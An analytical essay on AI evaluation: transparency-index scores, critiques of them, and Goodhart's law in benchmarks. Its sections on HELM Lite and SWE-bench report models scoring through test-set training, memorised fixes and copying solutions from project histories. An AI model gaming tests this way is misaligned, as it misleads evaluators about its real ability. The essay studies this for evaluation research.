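Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, reported that the progress of 2024 had reversed. IBM received 95 points, the highest score in any edition, while xAI and Midjourney received 14 each. Much of the fall in the average came from the choice of companies. Four were new to the Index (Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Midjourney), and they averaged less than 22 points. The individual scores make it possible to compare like with like:

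| Companies compared | Average, 2024 | Average, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All those scored that year | 58 | 41 |
| The nine scored in both years | 55 | 49 |
| The seven that wrote their own reports in both years | 56 | 54 |

Among the nine companies scored in both years, the average fell by about six points instead of 17. Two of the nine, Anthropic and Mistral, did not write reports in 2025, so the team searched for their information as it had in 2023. Without them, the average fell by about two points. Reports prepared by the team scored about half as high as companies' own reports, partly because companies can disclose information that no search would find.

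Leaving them out also ignores that declining to write a report is itself a step away from openness. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of the companies approached agreed to submit reports in 2024, and 30% did in 2025. The other seven companies' scores changed little on average, but IBM gained 31 points and Writer 16, while Meta lost 29 and OpenAI 14.

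The indicators also changed. Of the 100 in 2025, 55 were new, 36 were adapted from old ones and nine were the same. The team made several stricter. A company could previously earn a point for a vague description of what its model could do, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had deliberately trained for. A few indicators became easier. For instance, companies had to name only their five largest sources of each kind of data. A company whose practices had not changed could therefore have gained or lost points, and adjusting the list of companies does not correct for that.

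Withdrawn disclosures are better evidence of a real decline, because they do not depend on the scoring. In 2024 OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as the provider of its computing power, but in 2025 it named no provider. Meta disclosed the type and number of chips used to train an earlier model, but only the type for Llama 4. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) notes that Meta also published no technical report for Llama 4. Wan and colleagues present these as examples, not a full count. The examples show that some important developers became more secretive, but not how much the industry as a whole did.

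AI21 Labs first published its carbon emissions during the 2024 Index, and this disclosure was one of the Index's clearest results. A year later, the company did not disclose emissions for its new model. Developers release new models often, so a disclosure obtained for one model may have to be obtained again for the next.

The Index still had some influence in 2025. Companies gained almost ten points on average by clarifying or adding information while they discussed their provisional scores with the team. Wan and colleagues also report that the process led some companies to describe for the first time how they protect their models from theft. IBM's answers closely followed the format of the team's examples, which fits the idea that concrete targets help. But IBM already had a reason to be open, since it sells to businesses and advertises its models as trustworthy. Writer and AI21 Labs, the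 next two in the ranking, also sell mainly to businesses.

### Large developers and the case for mandates

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored between 31 and 46 in 2025. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid a particularly low ranking but have no strong reason to seek a high one. If so, public scoring might bring a large developer up to a respectable level but no further.

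The scores alone cannot establish that motive. The five companies have the staff to write detailed acceptable use policies, which earn points, and strong reasons to say little about data and computing power. Copyright lawsuits make it risky to describe training data. Anthropic said it withheld information on 27 indicators to protect its competitive advantage and intellectual property. Google argued that details of its computing could help competitors and make its models easier to reverse-engineer. A company with such concerns could easily end up in the middle without considering its rank. xAI, a prominent developer, evidently tolerated a place at the bottom.

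In 2024, before the scores fell, Bommasani and colleagues urged policymakers to consider legal intervention on subjects where companies had hardly improved, such as access to training data. Wan and colleagues renewed the argument in 2025, after finding that companies remained especially secretive about training data, computing power, the use of their models and the effects on society. The researchers did not expect the market to bring improvement on many of these subjects. IBM had satisfied all 34 indicators on the resources behind its model, so disclosure was clearly possible. Mistral and Midjourney had satisfied none of them, and neither customers nor the Index had made them disclose this information.

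Bommasani has worked on such rules himself. The policy briefs on his website include an assessment of whether developers complied with a draft of the EU AI Act and a proposal for two tiers of obligations under it. He was later one of 13 independent experts who wrote the Code of Practice that explains how developers can comply with the Act. He was also a lead author of a 2025 California report on frontier AI policy that recommended more transparency. Later that year, the state passed a law requiring developers to disclose how they handle the risks of their most advanced models.

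The EU rules took effect in August 2025, with penalties from August 2026. They require developers to publish a summary of their training data, about which companies had disclosed little in every edition of the Index. The Code can only encourage other public disclosures. Companies that had signed it, fully or in part, scored 11.2 points higher on average than the rest, but Wan and colleagues do not attribute the difference to the Code, because it appeared too late to affect the scores. They did find one change in content, which was that Google added harmful manipulation to the risks in its safety framework, matching a category in the Code.

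Wan and colleagues expect the legal requirement to raise scores from the 2026 edition onwards. They revised the training-data indicators to match the EU's template, so a company that obeys the law should gain points almost automatically. Such an increase would be evidence that the law worked, and the Index would be acting mainly as what Bommasani called a lens. But Wan and colleagues also say that the 2023 Index contributed to the Act's transparency requirements and to a bill in the US Congress. If they are right, the Index may influence companies more through lawmakers than through the embarrassment of a low score.

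## Can a benchmark that steers developers still measure them?

The main objection to using public benchmark scores to steer AI developers is that it gives them a reason to raise their scores by whatever means is easiest. The more developers care about a benchmark, the less a high score may reveal about their models. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart and usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

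A score can lose its meaning in at least three ways. Developers may train a model on the test questions, so that it remembers the answers instead of working them out. This can happen by accident, because developers collect much of their data from the web, where many tests are published. Developers may also do whatever earns points with the least effort, such as writing a policy document when the test's makers hoped for a change in practice. Or they may work honestly on what the test scores, when that is only loosely related to what people wanted.

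Bommasani does not mention Goodhart's law in the essay. He acknowledges that researchers have found validity problems in popular benchmarks, but he discusses them only as a reason to doubt whether continued use of an old benchmark is legitimate. He invited responses, but no sustained published reply has been found. Critics have instead addressed the Index, HELM's leaderboards and benchmarks in general, which are attempts to put the essay's recommendations into practice.

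### EleutherAI's critique of the Index

Nathan Lambert, SE Gyges, Stella Biderman and Aviya Skowron published a long critique of the Index on EleutherAI's blog in October 2023, the month it first appeared. They argued that the Index measures how well a company documents a commercial product rather than transparency. Researchers usually call a project transparent if outsiders can obtain the data, the model and the evaluation procedure and check the results. According to the critics, a developer that prioritized those things could score as low as 30.

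The critics counted only three points out of 100 for what they considered the two most basic questions. One was for releasing the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, and two were for access to its data. GPT-4 scored 48, although OpenAI had disclosed nothing substantial about how it made the model. The critics thought an index designed for researchers would have given it zero. Companies earned many points for describing how they ban users or what harm their models might do. The critics argued that warning people about a product's harms does not make its seller more transparent.

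The critics cited Goodhart's law and predicted that the Index would become "a mostly pay-to-win game", because a large company could hire people to write something about every item, while small groups could not afford to. They were partly right. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that scores depend considerably on companies' effort, and some of the 2024 disclosures revealed very little. One was OpenAI's note about its withdrawn detector of machine-written text. The critics had objected to the indicator on detection from the start because no reliable method existed.

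But the largest companies have not won the game, since in 2025 they finished far behind Writer and AI21 Labs, which are much smaller.

### The dispute over BLOOM-Z

The critics' main example was BLOOM-Z, an open model from a research collaboration called BigScience. They rescored it at 85, while the highest score in the published 2023 results was 54. The Index team had recorded that BLOOM-Z's makers did not disclose who owned the computers they used, but the information was in the model's paper. The critics also said the team had wrongly withheld at least seven points for missing rules on use that were already in the model's licence. More than ten other indicators, such as the number of people the model affects, made little sense for a research model that anyone can download. Hugging Face, which hosts BLOOM-Z, would have had to monitor its users to answer some of them.

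The critics disclosed that they had worked on BLOOM-Z or belonged to institutions involved in it. Their score of 85 is therefore an interested party's estimate, though readers can check some of the corrections against the model's documents. Lambert (2023) posted what appears to be an earlier version of the critique, *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency*, in which the critics gave BLOOM-Z 87 rather than 85 and said that adopting the Index as regulation would be "a textbook example of regulatory capture". In the version on EleutherAI's blog, the critics omit that phrase and apologise for overlooking the point awarded for releasing weights.

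The Index team replied in correspondence that releasing weights helps a developer on six indicators, including those on version numbers and change logs. The critics answered that GPT-4 had received five of those six points even though OpenAI had not released its weights, which makes the reply weak. The team also said it would award points to a developer that stated it does not store or sell user data. This is consistent for an index of disclosure, but a project that has never stored or sold user data can lose points for not saying so.

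The 2023 Index paper had already warned that companies can use transparency to deflect scrutiny or treat it as a game, and that a transparent company is not necessarily a responsible one. The critics complained that the team had listed these dangers and then designed an index that was subject to them.

Later editions addressed some of the criticism. In 2024 the team switched to using developers' own reports, which Bommasani and colleagues noted made the team less likely to miss published information. The team also replaced BLOOM-Z with StarCoder, another open research model, whose developers finished among the top three on the same 100 indicators. This result counts against the claim that the indicators were systematically biased against open models. It fits the complaint about paperwork better, since an open project did well once its developers filled in the form.

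The 2025 indicators include one each for open weights, outside access to the training data, and whether outsiders could recreate the data from its description. The team also merged overlapping questions on risks, limitations and trustworthiness, which the critics had said gave those subjects hidden extra weight. Wan and colleagues describe the revision as an update for a changed industry, so it is unclear whether the critique influenced it. Open weights still earn only one point in 100, and DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, which all release the weights of their main models, averaged 30.

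Whether that is too low depends on what the transparency is for. A researcher who wants to study a model needs the weights, while a regulator may care more about where the data came from and who was harmed. Combining these into a single total requires a value judgment about which matters more, and readers can't see that judgment from the total alone.

### Small models that beat the HELM Lite leaders

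In *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks*, Hasan, Babar and colleagues (2025) tested how high a developer could score by training on the test. They used HELM Lite, which has ten scenarios and publishes its questions, metrics and code. They trained six small versions of older models (BART, T5 and GPT-2), with 23 million to 220 million parameters, directly on the test sets.

In one experiment, they trained each model on a single scenario. A BART model trained on MMLU, the set of exam questions, scored 89.7% on it, higher than any model on the leaderboard on 1 May 2025, but below 3% on each of the other nine scenarios. In another experiment, they trained the models on nine scenarios and kept the tenth unseen. The table compares some of the results for a BART model of 69 million parameters with the best published scores.

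| Scenario | Leaderboard's best model | Its score (%) | Small BART (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80.9 | 88.5 |
| LegalBench (legal reasoning) | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 75.7 | 99.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95.6 | 98.0 |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| OpenBookQA (science questions, unseen) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.2 | 0.0 |

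The small BART would have ranked first on all nine scenarios it had trained on, and even the version with 23 million parameters would have done so on eight. Averaging the scores would not have exposed the trick. Even with a zero on one scenario, the 69-million-parameter model averages 83.7% over all ten. A hypothetical model with the best leaderboard score on every scenario would average only 76.7%.

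Hasan and colleagues deliberately built a worst case, and they did not test HELM's measures of bias, fairness, calibration or toxicity. Anyone who tried to use one of these models would quickly find it useless. The experiment shows that a high score on a public test is not enough to distinguish memorization from ability, but it does not show that any developer on the leaderboard cheated. Partial exposure to test data would be much harder to notice in a capable model. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests, so outsiders usually cannot check for such exposure.

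### How SWE-bench Verified wore out

Developers did adopt SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks from 12 open-source software projects. A model receives a project's code and a description of a problem, then writes a fix that must pass automatic tests the model cannot see. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024, after three experts had reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks, and it became a standard part of model announcements. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and urged other developers to stop too.

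OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. One is that many tests were faulty. Engineers examined 138 tasks that an OpenAI model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests rejected correct fixes because they required details that the task description didn't mention. One test required a function called "get_annotation", a name the model could only guess.

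That makes about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that failed all of them would score at most about 84%, and the best score was already 80.9%. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* earlier estimated an error rate of 5–10% and now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

The other reason is that some of the tasks were in the models' training data. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three could reproduce the official fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. The two faults made each other worse, since a model that can reproduce the official fix can also supply the names that the hidden tests require. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark. It had some commercial interest in retiring a test that Anthropic's models had usually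 led, but it found the same problem in its own model.

The tests were also a poor proxy for useful work. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four people who maintain three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written fixes without knowing who or what had written them. They also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had accepted in the past, and approved only 68% of those. METR therefore adjusted for their strictness:

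adjusted score = share of fixes the maintainers accept ÷ 0.68

Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written fixes that passed the automatic tests. Their objections ranged from untidy code to fixes that did not solve the problem. The models had only one attempt and could not respond to comments. The newest model was from 2025, so the result does not show what current models can do.

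If developers had been putting the score ahead of useful code, the gap between the two measures should have widened. The automatic score rose 9.6 points a year faster than the maintainers' score, but the standard error was 5.5. Among models that led the field when they appeared, the difference was 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. METR's data clearly show that the benchmark overstated usefulness, but there is only weak evidence that the overstatement grew.

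Goodhart's law therefore explains only part of the decline. The faulty tests were there from the start and would have misled people even if no developer had cared about the benchmark. The exposure is closer to what the law predicts, because the benchmark's popularity spread its tasks and their solutions across the web. A benchmark that no longer measures developers well may still have steered them successfully, if their models got better at programming while they pursued it.

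OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro. The best models' scores on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. According to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation on 8 July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks were broken, some because their tests were too strict and others because their tests let incomplete fixes pass. If so, at least ten points of the 80.3% came from broken tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reported that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

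### Should validity come first?

Bommasani later co-wrote *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025), which puts much more weight on validity. He and his co-authors credit benchmarks with encouraging researchers to pursue shared directions, but argue that fixed benchmarks are poor guides to how AI products perform in real use. They want tests that give consistent results and predict what happens outside the laboratory, and that researchers keep correcting against evidence from actual use. By December 2023, fewer than 6% of evaluations of generative AI accounted for how people interact with the system.

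They use car safety as one model. The industry first concentrated on drivers' mistakes, and later on how well a car protects the people inside it. In Europe, the idea of a safe car then grew to include protecting pedestrians and cyclists. The tests changed the cars while people kept revising what they meant by safety.

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, similarly argue that evaluating generative AI is a problem of social science measurement. They say that treating it this way could let people with different perspectives join the debate about what a concept means. That would support Bommasani's pluralism, because someone who cannot build a benchmark may still have a view on what counts as fair.

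Weidinger and colleagues still treat evaluation as political, writing that "evaluations are not neutral" because choosing what to test favours some issues over others. Their view also fits Bommasani's standard of success, since a test that is a poor proxy fails both to measure developers and to steer them as intended.

The two works differ on timing. Validating a test against real use is slow, while a benchmark gains influence by being available when developers need one. Bommasani urges benchmark makers to plan for adoption but does not ask them to establish validity first. Given the inertia he describes, a field that adopts a faulty benchmark may be unable to abandon it once the faults are found. His argument depends on benchmarks being valid, and the later paper adds that requirement.

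### Ideas that lose on today's benchmarks

A valid benchmark could still do harm by drawing people away from other work. Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, borrow the biological term "exaptation" for a trait that evolved for one purpose and later served another, as when bones in the jaws of early mammals became part of the middle ear. Ideas can also become valuable for unexpected reasons, but only if somebody keeps working on them in the meantime. Benchmarks make this harder, because a new approach has to compete immediately with methods that researchers have tuned for years.

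In the late 1990s, neural networks did worse on benchmarks than a rival method called support vector machines, and many researchers switched. Neural translation systems existed by 1997, but statistical ones dominated for many years afterwards. ImageNet and WMT, Bommasani's favourite examples, helped persuade the field once neural networks could outperform other methods, but the ideas had survived because some people kept working on them while the results were worse.

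All of these ideas eventually succeeded, so we can't tell from them how many others disappeared. Lotfi and colleagues concede this and compare their case to conservation, where people protect species without knowing which will prove essential. They also cite evidence that AI research has stopped becoming more thematically diverse, but they accept that computing costs and the structure of the industry contributed.

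Lotfi and colleagues' argument is strongest for goals such as safety and alignment, because people disagree about what it means for a model to be aligned. Whether a photograph contains a bird, by contrast, does not depend on who is testing. If the field adopts a benchmark too early, it may settle on whichever definition became popular first. Bommasani hoped that evaluation could serve many values at once, but a benchmark can only include values that someone already knows how to score. Lotfi and colleagues would keep benchmarks but make room for other work, for example by having conferences accept some papers for novelty and others for benchmark results.

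### Refreshed tests, hidden tests and outside graders

Developers adopt a benchmark easily if it is public, cheap, automatic and stable from year to year. Each of the usual remedies for Goodhart's law weakens at least one of these properties.

Refreshing the questions, as Bommasani recommends, makes memorised answers less useful, but new models can't then be compared with older ones unless someone retests those. A measure can be revised and still be widely trusted. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of the Human Development Index, which changed several times in the 1990s and 2000s, largely because of academic criticism. But someone has to pay for revisions, and Stanford no longer revises HELM. A new version may also have faults. OpenAI, for example, stopped recommending SWE-Bench Pro after less than five months. Lotfi and colleagues add that assumptions about evaluation are far harder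 to revise once they become legal standards.

Hidden test sets, such as the photographs that the Gender Shades researchers kept from companies, protect better against training on the test. Hasan and colleagues recommend using private or changing tests alongside public ones. But outsiders cannot check a hidden test for mistakes. Engineers found the faults in SWE-bench Verified by reading its tasks, and EleutherAI could dispute BLOOM-Z's score because the Index team had published its indicators. Developers would have to trust whoever holds the questions, which probably favours the well-known institutions that already make most benchmarks. Hiding a test also does not make it a better proxy for what it is meant to measure.

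Outside graders can judge work by standards closer to the real goal, but they are slow, expensive and inconsistent. METR's four maintainers covered 95 of the 500 tasks and rejected about a third of the human-written fixes their projects had once accepted. OpenAI favours tests that experts write privately and trained reviewers grade, an approach it calls "resource-intensive". By contrast, Weidinger and colleagues note that a researcher could run an older benchmark such as SQuAD on a laptop in a few hours. Costly grading would make evaluation even less accessible to people without large budgets.

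AI may reduce the expense. When OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro, it used AI agents to investigate suspicious tasks, and a researcher made the final decision. This process identified 200 broken tasks. A separate review, in which five human engineers checked each task, identified 249.
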